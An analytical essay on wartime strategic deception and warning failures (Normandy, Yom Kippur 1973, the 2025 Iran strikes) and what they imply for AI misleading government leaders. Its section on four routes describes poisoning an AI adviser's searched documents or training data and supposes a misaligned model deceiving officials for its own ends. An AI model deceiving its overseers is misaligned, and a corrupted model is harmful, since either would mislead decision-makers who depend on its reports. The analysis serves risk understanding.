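# What wartime deception implies about AI manipulating state decision-makers

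## How strategic deception works and how a warning reaches a leader

Strategic deception is a planned effort to make a state's leaders or commanders believe something false and act on it. Armies have practised it since antiquity, and the best-known cases are from the Second World War. Before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, it passed off the troops gathering on the Soviet border as part of an exercise linked to an invasion of Britain. In 1944 the Western Allies led the German command to believe that the Normandy landings were the prelude to a larger landing at the Pas de Calais. The Allies did not intend to make a second landing, but strong German forces stayed near Calais for six weeks to meet it.

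AI systems can now forge photographs and recordings, draft intelligence reports and advise officials. People disagree about whether past wartime deceptions imply that AI will make it easier to get a government to act on a falsehood, partly because a single case can often be interpreted in several ways. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a collection that the US Naval Postgraduate School prepared for the CIA, describes how dozens of clues to German intentions reached the Soviets in 1941, and how Stalin apparently explained the warnings away as Allied provocation. One reader may credit German skill in telling Stalin what he already expected, while another may conclude that Stalin largely deceived himself. Germany also could not hide the build-up and had to find an innocent explanation for it, which suggests that a deceiver controls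 little of the evidence. None of the governments in these cases took advice from a machine, so any lesson about AI is an inference, usually one that the historians did not draw.

### The parts of a deception

Daniel and colleagues define deception as the deliberate misrepresentation of reality to gain a competitive advantage. It includes keeping secrets and telling lies, but a lie counts as deception only if someone believes it. They give every deception three goals in sequence: to shape the target's beliefs, to influence the target's actions through those beliefs, and to benefit from those actions. They think success should be measured by the benefit, though accounts of deception often declare success once the target believes the deception.

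Planners therefore start with the enemy decision they want to influence. The US Army field manual *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) gives the example of making an enemy hold its armoured reserve where it cannot interfere with the first 36 hours of an attack. The target is the person or body whose decision the deceiver wants to change, in this case whoever commands the reserve. Enemy intelligence officers are normally only a means of reaching the target.

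The deceiver next writes the deception story, the false account it wants the target to believe. The US Army tells its planners to write the story from the enemy's side, so that it reads like the enemy's own intelligence estimate. Most of the story should be true. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4*, the manual for all the US services, recommends a very high ratio of real to false indicators, since the target will check what it can. A good story also has to fit what the target already expects.

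The story travels through channels, meaning any routes by which information reaches the target, such as agents, sensors, newspapers and AI systems. Most channels also carry plenty of information that the deceiver did not put there. A channel is controlled when the deceiver decides what it carries and the target still trusts it. An example is a captured spy who keeps radioing home under his captors' direction.

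The last part is feedback, the deceiver's knowledge of whether the target believes the story. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide this into "see, think, do": whether the target saw the staged event, whether it drew the intended conclusion, and what it then did. Troop movements may reveal what the target did, but the deceiver needs a spy or a broken code to learn what it concluded. Daniel and colleagues point out that a target that discovers the scheme can mislead the deceiver by sending back false reactions. The target's efforts to detect deception and limit its effect are called counterdeception.

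### Making the target certain, or making it unsure

Deceptions work on the target's uncertainty in one of two directions. Misleading deception makes the target confident in one false belief. Ambiguity-increasing deception multiplies the possibilities that the target must consider. (The literature often labels them M-type and A-type.)

*Deception Maxims*, a paper that the CIA sponsored in April 1980, uses a simple game to show how ambiguity helps an attacker. The attacker can strike either of two sites, and the defender can guard only one. If neither side knows the other's choice, the attacker strikes the undefended site half the time. If the attacker invents a third site and the defender believes it is real, the defender has to guess among three sites and guards the one under attack only a third of the time. The attacker's chance of success rises to two-thirds.

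With *n* sites that look equally likely, the attacker's chance of success is (*n* − 1)/*n*, so each further phantom site adds less. The third site adds about 17 percentage points and the fourth about 8. Misleading deception can achieve more, because success is certain if the attacker convinces the defender that the attack will come at one real site and then strikes the other.

The misleading story also does worse when the defender sees through it, because the defender then knows which site the attacker wanted left open and guards it. Seeing through the phantom site only returns the defender to guessing between two sites, which still gives the attacker an even chance. If the defender believes either kind of story with probability *q*, the misleading story succeeds with probability *q* and the phantom site with probability 1/2 + *q*/6. The two are equal at *q* = 0.6, so the attacker does better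 with the phantom site below that value and with the misleading story above it. This is one reason feedback is so useful to the attacker, who would otherwise have to guess *q*.

Real targets hedge, so Daniel and colleagues treat misleading and ambiguity-increasing deceptions as ends of a continuum. They put the Stalin case close to the misleading end, quoting the historian Barton Whaley's verdict that the Germans had made him "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". They place the Calais deception about three-quarters of the way toward that end, because German forces were thickest at Calais but still covered the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg. They add that a misleading deception can become an ambiguity-increasing one if the target delays its decision. According to the US Army manual, misleading deceptions are harder to plan because they require comprehensive knowledge of the enemy's procedures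 and intelligence systems. The manual recommends using them against strong-minded commanders who accept risk, while ambiguity works better on indecisive ones.

### From sensor to leader

The deceiver's channels feed into the target's warning chain, which the target built to protect itself. The chain runs from a sensor or source through analysts and advisers to the leader who decides. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, found surprisingly little consensus among US intelligence agencies on how to define "warning". One common division, used by Jack Davis of the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, distinguishes tactical warning of a specific attack from strategic warning, which concerns broader dangers and general preparedness. Both types have to pass through the same kind of chain to reach the leader.

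A satellite image of tanks near a border, for example, shows that they were there at a particular time, but not what lay under cloud or outside the frame. If the source is a person, that person's motives will also affect the report. Collectors have far more material than anyone could read, so they choose what to pass on and may attach a note on its reliability. Daniel and colleagues list what can happen to a deceiver's signal by this point or soon after. The target may receive it intact and understand it as the deceiver intended. But it may also, like a true signal, be garbled on the way, never arrive, or arrive intact and be misread or dismissed.

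The analyst interprets the evidence. A photograph of forty tanks seldom shows whether they are there for an exercise or an attack, so preconceptions have much of their effect at this stage. Once the analyst describes the tanks as "an exercise" or "preparations for an attack", people start to overlook the other explanation.

Gatekeepers, as Daniel and colleagues call them, sit above the analysts, screen their assessments and decide which go forward. They also put an agency's standing behind a single view. Dissent tends to get lost, along with the context that gave a detail its meaning. FABBS (2019), a federation of behavioural-science associations, describes an example from research by David Broniatowski of George Washington University. US intelligence learned that Iraq had tried to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes of a particular size and thickness, and wrongly concluded that Saddam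 Hussein was starting to enrich uranium. Policymakers received the measurements without the context they needed to interpret them. Broniatowski argues that a precise detail can mislead more than a rough summary that gets the meaning right.

Advisers then turn the assessment into something a leader can act on, often odds, which can vary a good deal from one adviser to another. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) recounts how US officials debated in spring 2011 whether Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad, Pakistan. After roughly 40 intelligence reviews, opinions still differed widely when President Obama met his advisers.

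The leader adds a judgement about costs and politics, and may stop the warning there. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, lists reasons from the research literature: leaders may be too busy, may distrust the person who brings the warning, or may have political motives for setting it aside. She proposes to grade a warning separately on the quality of the analysis, on its passage through the organisation and on the leader's receptivity, because it can do well on one and badly on another. The months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 fit her scheme. As The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* describes them, the warnings were correct and early, yet the heaviest sanctions and most of the increase in lethal aid came only after Russian forces had crossed the border. (Some of that delay may have been policy rather than disbelief. A government can accept a forecast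 and still prefer to wait.)

Deception planners also study this chain. US doctrine uses the term "filter" for any point in a channel that combines, condenses or slants information on its way to the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that a filter may change the content, add context or delay delivery, so a deceiver has to predict how the target's staff will change the story before it reaches the target.

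### Missed attacks and false alarms

A warning chain can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a 2016 article that revisits Pearl Harbor, models an analyst who must decide whether to alert her chief or wait to learn more. She revises the odds of an attack with each new signal and considers how much time a response would need.

Unless the evidence itself improves, raising the threshold for an alarm reduces false alarms but misses more attacks, and lowering it does the reverse. Suppose an attack is coming in 10 of 1,000 tense weeks. A warning chain that sounds the alarm on modest evidence might catch 9 of the 10 attacks, but also give a false alarm in a tenth of the other 990 weeks. That makes 99 false alarms and 9 true ones, so only one alarm in twelve is real. If the analysts demand stronger evidence, the false alarms might fall to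 about 10, but the chain might catch only 6 attacks.

The right threshold for acting depends on the loss from each kind of error. Let *p* be the probability of an attack, *M* the loss from missing it and *F* the loss from a false alarm. If acting in time averts the loss, a leader should act once *pM* exceeds (1 − *p*)*F*. The threshold is a probability of 1 per cent when *M* is 99 times *F*, and 50 per cent when the two losses are equal, as they might be if a false nuclear alert led to a launch.

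Better evidence from independent sensors can ease the trade-off. These sensors work by different physical means and share no common point of failure. Suppose two of them each catch 90 per cent of attacks and each give a false alarm 10 per cent of the time. Requiring both to agree catches 81 per cent of attacks and cuts false alarms to 1 per cent. The single chain caught 60 per cent at that false-alarm rate. The gain shrinks or vanishes if the sensors fail together, for example because both feed the same faulty software.

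People stop responding to warnings after repeated false alarms. This is the cry-wolf effect, and a deceiver can produce it on purpose. According to the US Army manual, Egypt mobilised its reservists 23 times before it attacked Israel in 1973, and one source had given Israel so many wrong dates for an attack that nobody believed the real one. After such alarms, leaders may ask for certainty before they act again. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, uses the 1973 war and Pearl Harbor to argue against military plans that rely on an unambiguous warning. In the terms used above, such plans set the threshold so high that the chain will miss most attacks.

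### Four ways AI can mislead a leader

Daniel and colleagues wrote in 1980 about spies, newspapers and satellites. They did not extend their account to AI, but they held that the variety of possible channels is unlimited, and a system that condenses diplomatic cables for a minister is one such channel. An AI adviser, meaning an AI system that gives officials summaries, assessments or recommendations, can work at several points in the warning chain at once. It may translate the intercept, draft the assessment and cut it to a page. At each point it filters information and introduces a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

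A false belief can reach the leader by four routes, and they call for different remedies.

An adversary can use AI to forge evidence, such as a set of invented documents or a deepfake (audio, video or an image made by AI to pass as a record of a real person or event). The falsehood enters at the start of the chain, so everyone who handles it afterward may be working honestly. This is ordinary strategic deception with forgeries that are easier to make, and the target's other channels can still contradict it. Language models may also help write the false story, since it has to imitate the known style of the target's own intelligence estimates.

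An adversary can also corrupt an AI system that the target uses, for instance by planting text in the documents the system searches or by tampering with its training data. The falsehood then enters in the middle of the chain and carries the authority of the target's own staff. An adversary that can dictate the system's output to officials has a controlled channel. Much tampering would probably give only occasional influence, and the adversary could not be sure when it would take effect.

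An AI system may also simply make an error, such as inventing a source or dropping the word "possibly" from an analyst's sentence. Under the definitions above this is not deception, because nobody chose the story or planned to gain from it. Counterdeception, which looks for signs of an adversary, would find none. Such errors can harm a decision as much as deception does, and the aluminium tubes case showed that human staffs can make them without AI.

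Finally, a misaligned model, an AI model that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could deceive officials for its own ends. This would be deception in the full sense, because the model would shape officials' beliefs in order to gain from their actions. But the model would be inside the target's own warning chain, where it would see which questions officials ask and which drafts they accept. That would give it closer feedback than most wartime deceivers could get. The wartime record cannot show how likely this is, because it includes no deceiver of this kind.

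Officials may struggle to tell whether a foreign service planted a false line in a morning briefing or the software generated it, because the line looks the same either way. Verifying where a photograph came from also doesn't prevent a model from misreading a genuine one.

There are four main readings of the wartime record, and which route deserves the most worry depends on the reading. One holds that leaders are easy to deceive, because a good deception story confirms what they already expect. Another holds that deception is hard, because the deceiver must control enough of the target's sources to keep the truth from contradicting the story. A more sceptical view is that governments mostly mislead themselves, with little help from an enemy. The newest view is that the main danger is an AI adviser that officials have learned to trust, whatever the cause of its errors.

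## The view that leaders are easily deceived because deception confirms what they expect

Richards Heuer (1981), a former CIA officer, argued in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* that human psychology gives the deceiver a large advantage from the start. He drew on experiments about how people judge uncertain evidence. He held that deceptions seldom fail when they reinforce what the target already believes, because the target will explain away most contrary evidence. If so, leaks and uncontrolled channels do less damage to a deception than planners fear.

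Military planners had long used a similar idea, called Magruder's principle after a Confederate general. The US Army's *FM 90-2*, a 1980s manual on battlefield deception, holds that it is generally easier to maintain an enemy's existing belief than to change it with false evidence. It gives Normandy as the most striking case. Hitler and almost all his senior advisers thought the Allies would land at the Pas de Calais. The Allies knew this from reading German ciphers, so their deception only had to support what Hitler already believed.

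### Habits of judgement that favour the deceiver

Heuer argues that people fit new facts to old beliefs, and do so most when the facts are unclear. Intelligence analysts are vulnerable to this because they usually start work on a problem when the evidence is poorest. He cites an experiment by Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter in which seeing a blurred picture first made it harder for people to recognise the picture even after it had sharpened. In his most extreme historical example, British intelligence tried to discredit a German agent it had turned, so that Germany would put more trust in other agents under British control. The Germans refused to believe that he was disloyal, however blatantly he behaved.

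Facts also tend to arrive in small pieces, and no single piece makes an analyst reconsider. Heuer's evidence for this is an official review rather than an experiment. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, US analysts said they had hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's and had never reviewed the evidence as a whole. Suppose, for example, that an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 5 per cent, then receives ten independent reports, each 1.5 times as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not. One report raises the chance only to about 7 per cent, a change that is easy to dismiss, but all ten together raise it to 75 per cent. An analyst who dismisses each report and returns to 5 per cent before reading the next never goes above about 7 per cent.

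A deceiver can exploit this by changing things slowly. According to the US Army manual, Germany jammed British radar at the same time every day before three of its warships broke out of Brest in February 1942. The British operators got used to the interference and blamed it on atmospheric conditions.

Even people who do revise an estimate usually move it too little, because the first figure acts as an anchor. Ward Edwards, whose work Heuer cites, showed this with bags of poker chips. One bag is 70 per cent red and the other 70 per cent blue. Someone picks a bag at random, draws twelve chips, replacing each one before the next draw, and gets eight red and four blue. The odds that this is the mostly red bag are (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97 per cent. Most people answer between 70 and 80 per cent. Telling people about anchoring does not seem to cure it. In an experiment by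 Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, participants still showed the bias after seeing their errors and being urged to correct for them.

People are also more confident in a small amount of consistent evidence than in a large body of evidence with some contradictions. Heuer takes this finding from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and compares it to reading too much into two or three coin tosses that all land heads. A deceiver can therefore persuade with very few reports if nothing credible contradicts them. This is why Heuer endorses the planners' rule of controlling as many channels as possible, though the rule is slightly at odds with his claim that uncontrolled channels seldom matter.

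Then there is evidence of doubtful reliability. Heuer's example is a report with an 80 per cent chance of being accurate. People tend to decide whether to believe such a report and then forget the doubt, so that 80 per cent becomes certainty (or, if they reject the report, it drops out of their thinking altogether). The error grows when one inference rests on another. Suppose an analyst concludes from an agent's report that an army is only exercising. The agent must be honest, the officer who spoke to him must have known the real plan, and the plan must not have changed since. If each of these is 80 per cent likely and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 51 per cent. An analyst who accepts them one at a time treats something close to a coin toss as settled. (The army might be exercising even if the agent is lying, so 51 per cent measures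 the strength of this argument, not the probability of the conclusion.)

Missing evidence may not expose a deception, because people can fail to notice that it is missing. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues showed one group a full diagram of the ways a system could fail and another group the same diagram with branches missing. The second group overlooked gaps that should have been obvious, and some of the people tested were experts in the field.

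Finally, an impression can persist after the evidence that created it has been discredited. Lee Ross and colleagues asked people to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones, and told them at random that they had done well or badly. The experimenters then admitted that they had invented the scores. The participants kept believing what the scores had implied about their ability, and so did people who had only watched. This may be because people make up an explanation for a result, and the explanation still seems plausible after they learn the result was false. Heuer infers that a double agent's reports may keep shaping his employers' opinions after they learn that the enemy controls him. They can tell themselves that the reports were true anyway, or doubt whoever exposed him.

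Heuer does not think general suspicion helps much. Analysts who suspect deception trust all their evidence less, so they rely more on their preconceptions, and the evidence they discard will probably be whatever does not fit. He cites ten cases, collected by Barton Whaley, in which detailed attack plans reached the enemy beforehand. The enemy believed all five sets of fake plans and rejected four of the five genuine ones.

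Ten cases is not many, and most of the other evidence comes from laboratories. Heuer repeated several of the experiments with classes of intelligence analysts and got similar results, but the demonstrations were small, informal and unpublished. He also concedes that it is hard to prove that a particular historical misjudgement came mainly from one of these biases. When the deceiver needs to change the target's mind, the same biases make the target harder to deceive. For such cases, Heuer advises the deceiver to open with strong, obvious evidence and quickly follow it with more, since the target may ignore or forget weak early hints.

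### Israel in October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. The attack surprised Israel even though it had exceptionally good intelligence sources. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Israeli general staff received Egypt's plans for crossing the Suez Canal, and the regular updates to them, almost in real time.

Israeli military intelligence relied on an assumption known in Israel as "the Concept". It held that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike deep inside Israel, above all at the air bases, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israel did not expect Egypt to have the necessary weapons working before 1975 or 1976 (Tal Tovy, *From Maneuvers to War*). The assumption was sensible at first. *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* (Amir Oren, 2023) traces it to documents and discussions that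 Ashraf Marwan passed to Israel. Marwan was the son-in-law of Egypt's late president Nasser and spied for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. But in October 1972 President Sadat settled on a smaller war, in which Egypt would take a strip eight to twelve kilometres wide on the far bank of the Suez Canal and hold it under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles. This plan did not require long-range weapons, but Israeli intelligence kept watching for them.

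Tovy describes how Sadat ordered an analysis of Israeli security thinking, based on press interviews with Israeli leaders, which were plentiful because an election was due that October. Egypt's planners then fed Israel information that confirmed what it already believed. Egyptian sources told a *Washington Post* reporter that the army's equipment was in poor repair and that its air defences had been wide open since Soviet advisers left in 1972, and the Israeli newspaper *Maariv* repeated the story. Other leaks described a rift between Egypt and Syria. Sadat's speeches turned to diplomacy and the economy, and the planners followed Israeli press coverage for feedback.

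Egypt passed off its preparations at the canal as an exercise. Its army had held manoeuvres every spring and autumn since 1968, and it scheduled the autumn ones for 1 to 7 October. Convoys had already carried bridging equipment to the canal several times and driven away, leaving some of it hidden there. Egypt called up about 140,000 reservists on 27 September and released many of them on 4 October. The written order for the exercise set the goal of conquering all of Sinai in seven days. Israel knew that the Egyptian army couldn't do this, so the order made the preparations look more like an exercise.

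An earlier alarm also worked in Egypt's favour. In April and May 1973 Israel received reports of troops, artillery and bridging equipment gathering at the canal. The Israeli army went on high alert, began to mobilise reserves and formed a new armoured division. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, insisted that war was very unlikely. When no attack came, his standing rose. Tovy considers it unclear whether Egypt had meant to attack in May, so Zeira may have been right only by luck.

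Israeli intelligence found an innocent explanation for most of the warnings that autumn. It thought Syria's build-up opposite the Golan Heights was a defensive precaution or preparation for an operation lasting a day at most, and that the Egyptian troops at the canal were there for the exercise. King Hussein of Jordan warned Prime Minister Golda Meir in person in late September, but he had no date. On 4 October the Soviet Union began flying its advisers and their families out of Egypt and Syria, which an exercise could not explain. Zeira later testified that this had troubled him, but he did not change his estimate. Intelligence officers in the navy and on the Syrian front thought the preparations were real, but their assessments did not reach the national leadership.

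The Daily Beast's *The Egyptian Spy Who Saved Israel in the Yom Kippur War* describes the compromise that ministers reached on 5 October. They expected a clear warning before any attack, so they put the regular army on its highest alert but did not mobilise the reserves, who made up 80 per cent of the ground forces. The Jewish Chronicle's *Yom Kippur War 50 years on* recounts that Marwan told the head of the Mossad in London, minutes before midnight, that the attack would come the next day. Military intelligence changed its assessment early on 6 October, which gave the army about ten hours' warning instead of the 24 to 48 it had counted on.

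American analysts made the same mistake. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) quotes an official review that called the intelligence "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate". A CIA report of 29 September described a Syrian plan to attack the Golan Heights with at least four divisions. On the day the war began, US intelligence was still reporting that neither side seemed bent on starting one. CIA historian Matthew Penney thinks the analysts debated the evidence and chose a plausible reading, rather than ignoring it. Sadat had "cried wolf" repeatedly in the previous two years, and the manoeuvres looked like those of earlier years.

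All of this fits Heuer's account closely, and 1973 was not an isolated case. He cites a study by Abraham Ben-Zvi of five surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor and the German invasion of the Soviet Union. In each, officials had signs of the coming attack but discounted them because they conflicted with long-held assumptions. But Heuer points out that the study did not look at cases in which officials rightly discounted alarming signs.

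Writers also disagree about which preconception left Israel unprepared. The political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph, in Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*, blames the leaders' certainty that they would have at least 48 hours' warning. Israel had secret listening devices to provide that warning, and Zeira later testified that he had regarded such sources as his insurance in case the analysts were wrong. Oren blames confidence in the regular army. He writes that Israel's leaders had set the "low probability" estimate aside 36 hours before the war but still left the reserves at home because they thought the regulars could hold any attack. Egypt's stories about its own weakness may have encouraged that confidence, but Israel had held it since its victory in 1967. If Oren is right, Egypt's success in reinforcing the Concept mattered less than the usual account suggests.

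### The strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman. Israeli officials told reporters afterwards that President Trump had pretended to oppose an attack so that Iran would not expect one soon. The US government did not confirm this. On 19 June the White House announced that Trump would decide within two weeks whether to join the war, and American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites two days later. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that some bombers had flown west over the Pacific as a decoy.

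The first of these deceptions may well have worked in the way Heuer describes. If Iran's leaders assumed that nobody would attack while talks were scheduled, a show of American reluctance only had to avoid disturbing that assumption. Israel killed several of Iran's most senior commanders in the first hours, which suggests that they did not expect an attack that night, but without evidence of what Iran's leaders were thinking, the reason remains a guess. The decoy flight fits Heuer's account less well. Iran had been under attack for more than a week by then and can hardly have felt safe, so the decoy could mislead its leaders only about the route and the timing.

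The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, once more during negotiations. This time Iran had good reason not to expect talks to protect it, and a US military build-up in the region was public knowledge. If anything surprised Iran, it was probably the hour and the targets.

It is also hard to know whether the talks were part of a deception in either year. Talks that end in an attack look like a ruse afterwards, even if the negotiators were sincere. Egypt's foreign minister met his American counterpart several times in 1973 without knowing about the deception plan, and Tovy likewise cannot establish whether the meetings were part of it.

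### Tailoring a story with AI

Heuer wrote long before language models, so applying his work to AI is an inference, based on how much labour deception takes. Egypt needed a dedicated team, working for months, to learn what Israel expected and to place stories that agreed with it. The Allies needed to break German ciphers to be sure of what Hitler thought about Calais. A language model can read every interview a minister has given, summarise what the minister seems to expect, and draft dozens of versions of a matching story. Governments and groups without skilled staff can therefore use the Egyptian method, though they would still lack the certainty that the Allies got from broken ciphers.

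The Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026), a republished commentary on nuclear risk, makes the claim most directly. It says AI-generated disinformation is influential because it is "tailored, scalable" and because it exploits cognitive weaknesses in nuclear command and warning. Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023) observe in *Deepfakes and International Conflict* that nearly any party to a conflict can now produce realistic audio, video and text of its opponent's leaders.

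*How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (*Foreign Affairs*, 29 December 2025), by Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, is the best-known warning about leaders in particular. Dumbacher points out that a US president can order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone, and may have only minutes to judge whether an attack has begun. The president also sees deepfakes on a phone and sometimes reposts them. In one of her scenarios, an American leader watches a deepfake and then mistakes a Russian missile test for the start of an attack. She wants governments to keep AI out of early warning, and suggests that presidents might have to confer with leaders of Congress before any nuclear first strike.

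Dumbacher's argument is mostly about speed and access, and does not depend on tailoring the deception to its target. In her scenario, the missile test is real and the forgery only misrepresents what it means, much as the Egyptian exercise gave a false explanation for real troops at the canal. Heuer's psychology would strengthen her argument here, because a leader who already expected a Russian attack would need little persuading. Dumbacher also suspects that policymakers may trust their own eyes and devices over an intelligence assessment.

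The two deepfakes she cites from the war in Ukraine are at least consistent with Heuer's view. In 2022 a fake President Zelensky told Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. Many people shared the video, but Ukraine fought on. In 2023 a fake President Putin announced a full mobilisation, and some people believed it. Russia had already called up reservists the year before, so the Putin fake fitted what people feared, while the Zelensky fake asked soldiers to stop fighting. But the two fakes differed in many other ways, and neither targeted a head of state. Gavin Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, accepts that deepfakes have become easier to make and harder to spot, but thinks that institutions can provide a safeguard that digital tools do not.

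### How much a confirming story adds

One objection to Heuer is that a story which confirms a leader's beliefs may change very little. Let *p*₀ be the chance that the target does what the deceiver wants without any deception, and *p*₁ the chance with it. The deception's effect is *p*₁ − *p*₀. Suppose a leader is already 90 per cent likely to keep his army at home, and a story raises that to 95 per cent. The deception will nearly always seem to have succeeded, but it has added only five percentage points. A story that contradicts the leader's beliefs might raise the chance from 10 per cent to 40, which adds thirty points even though the story would fail more often than not. Magruder's principle may therefore lead planners to choose the deceptions that seem to succeed most often but have the least effect. Surprise rates from past wars have the same weakness, since they measure only *p*₁.

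The US Army manual describes a deception that seems to have had no effect. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies tried to make Germany fear an invasion of Norway. They learned from decrypted messages that German troops were staying there, and concluded that the deception was working. But Hitler kept the troops in Norway because he thought of it as his "zone of destiny", not because of the deception.

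Heuer's defenders can answer that *p*₀ is the strength the belief would have once the target had seen the preparations, which may be much lower than its strength before the deceiver started preparing. Israel in 1973 is a rough comparison. In the spring, reports of troops and bridging equipment at the canal put the Israeli army on high alert, even though Zeira held to the Concept. In the autumn, similar reports came with an exercise to explain them, and Israel waited until the last day to mobilise. Israel may have waited because of the exercise or because of the false alarm in between, which Egypt perhaps never planned, and the surviving evidence does not separate their effects.

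The same test applies to forgeries made with AI. A minister may believe every fake report that agrees with him and still do only what he had already decided. Forgery should matter more when true reports are starting to change his mind and a fake one gives him a reason to ignore them.

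## The view that deception is hard because the deceiver must control the target's sources

The Normandy deception is also the best evidence for the opposite view, that deceiving a government takes conditions few deceivers have. Hitler may have expected a landing at the Pas de Calais from the start, but he kept expecting one for weeks after a very large army landed in Normandy on 6 June 1944. During those weeks the Allies controlled Germany's agents in Britain, read German ciphers and kept most other observers away from the English coast. If the deception depended on those advantages, it is a poor guide to what a deceiver without them can do.

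### Germany's agents in Britain

Germany began landing agents in Britain by parachute and small boat in September 1940, most of them poorly trained. MI5, the British security service, caught nearly all of them and gave the useful ones a choice between working for Britain and facing a trial that could end in execution. Some of the best agents had accepted German recruitment only to work for the Allies. MI5 officers ran each agent from day to day, while a committee under John Masterman, an Oxford historian, decided what the agents could report. Its members called it the Twenty Committee, because the Roman numeral for twenty, XX, is a double cross, and the operation became known as the Double-Cross system.

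Masterman later claimed, in *The Double-Cross System* (1972), that Britain had in effect run the German espionage network in the country. MI5 did not conclude until mid-1942 that it had missed no German agents, although British codebreakers had first read messages of the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, in December 1940. An agent whom MI5 had missed would probably have turned up in that traffic sooner or later.

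The agents had to earn German trust, which meant sending much true information. The committee therefore had to persuade the armed services to release real facts, and then had to keep the agents from small deceptions that might expose them. According to HistoryNet, the plan was to make the Germans value the agents, then use them for a major deception at D-Day. US doctrine has a similar rule, named after the political scientist Robert Axelrod. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025), a study of the lessons from Ukraine, lists it among ten maxims, saying that it can be worth keeping a deception asset in reserve until a better use comes along, despite the upkeep and the risk of wasting it.

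Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo, was the most successful of the agents. He had offered to spy for the Germans in Madrid, and for months he pretended to report from Britain while using a guidebook in Lisbon. MI5 brought him to London in 1942, where he and his case officer invented a network of more than two dozen sub-agents. Before the Allied landings in North Africa that November, he wrote an accurate letter about a convoy leaving Scotland. The letter was postmarked before the landings, but MI5 made sure it arrived too late to be useful. On D-Day the Allies let him radio a warning a few hours before the first troops reached the beaches. The German operator in Madrid wasn't listening, so Garbo could complain about the Germans' negligence, and they trusted him more than before.

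### The invented army group

In the deception story, Fortitude South, the First US Army Group under General George Patton would make the larger landing at Calais, crossing from south-east England once the Germans had moved their reserves. *A Bodyguard of Lies* (2019) dates the imaginary landing to mid-July, 45 days after D-Day, so the German command had a reason to keep waiting. The army group existed only on paper, although some of its divisions were real and later went to Normandy. A companion story, Fortitude North, placed a British army of 250,000 men in Scotland, ready to invade Norway.

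The Germans received this story in pieces. Agents reported small details, such as shoulder badges and convoys. Radio operators imitated the traffic of a headquarters and its divisions, and work crews moored dummy landing craft in east coast harbours for German aircraft to photograph. A Polish officer codenamed Brutus claimed to have a liaison job at Patton's headquarters and sent the Germans much of its order of battle (the list of its units and how they fitted together). German analysts then put together the picture of the army group themselves, which probably made them trust it more.

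The Allies also closed other channels, which was easier because Britain is an island. In April 1944 Britain barred visitors from a long strip of the coast and stopped most foreign diplomats from leaving the country or sending uncensored messages. Allied fighters made it dangerous for German aircraft to photograph southern England. German analysts that spring worked from agents' reports, intercepted radio and a few photographs, and the Allies influenced all three.

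The most useful falsehood may have been the inflated count of Allied divisions. British deception officers in Cairo had been inventing divisions since early in the war, and the Germans had kept many of them in their records. Michael Howard's official history, *Strategic Deception in the Second World War* (1990), and Thaddeus Holt's *The Deceivers* (2004) both treat this slow inflation as groundwork for Fortitude. In late May 1944 Hitler told the Japanese ambassador that the Allies had about 80 divisions in Britain, when they had about 50. He added that he expected landings in Normandy or Brittany, followed by the main attack across the Strait of Dover. The ambassador reported this to Tokyo, and the Allies decrypted his message a week before D-Day, which gave them unusually direct evidence that Hitler believed the deception story.

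The inflated count helps explain why the story could outlast the landings. By the end of June the Allies had roughly 25 divisions in Normandy. A German officer who knew the true total would have seen that half the Allied army was already there, and that the rest could hardly mount a second, larger invasion. An officer who believed the Allies had 80 divisions would have thought 55 were still in England.

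Shortly after midnight on 9 June, Garbo radioed that Normandy was a diversion and that Patton's divisions had not moved. The message reached Hitler's headquarters later that day. On 10 June the German command halted the 1st SS armoured division, which it had just ordered from Belgium to Normandy.

### How far the deception held the divisions at Calais

*Fortitude South*, a 1996 article in a US Army intelligence bulletin, calls the deception campaign a stunning success, as do most popular accounts. Craig Bickell is more sceptical of the popular claims in *Operation Fortitude South* (2000), a study of how the deception influenced German deployments.

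There are good grounds for scepticism, because Germany had reason to expect a landing at Calais before the Allies adopted the Fortitude plan. HistoryNet points out that Calais was the obvious place to land. The Channel is narrowest there, British-based fighters could spend longest over the beaches, and the port of Antwerp and the direct road to the Ruhr lay beyond. Germany already had its strongest coastal defences there, with the Fifteenth Army behind them. In November 1943, Hitler issued a directive predicting that the decisive battle would come in the region (mainly the Pas de Calais) from which Germany meant to bombard England with its new long-range weapons.

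The evidence for Garbo's influence can support either side. After the war Field Marshal Keitel, head of the German high command, said he was almost certain that the message of 9 June had caused the order to halt the 1st SS, but he was speaking from memory after a British officer had shown him the text. The German intelligence officer who handled the message had written on it that it confirmed what headquarters already thought.

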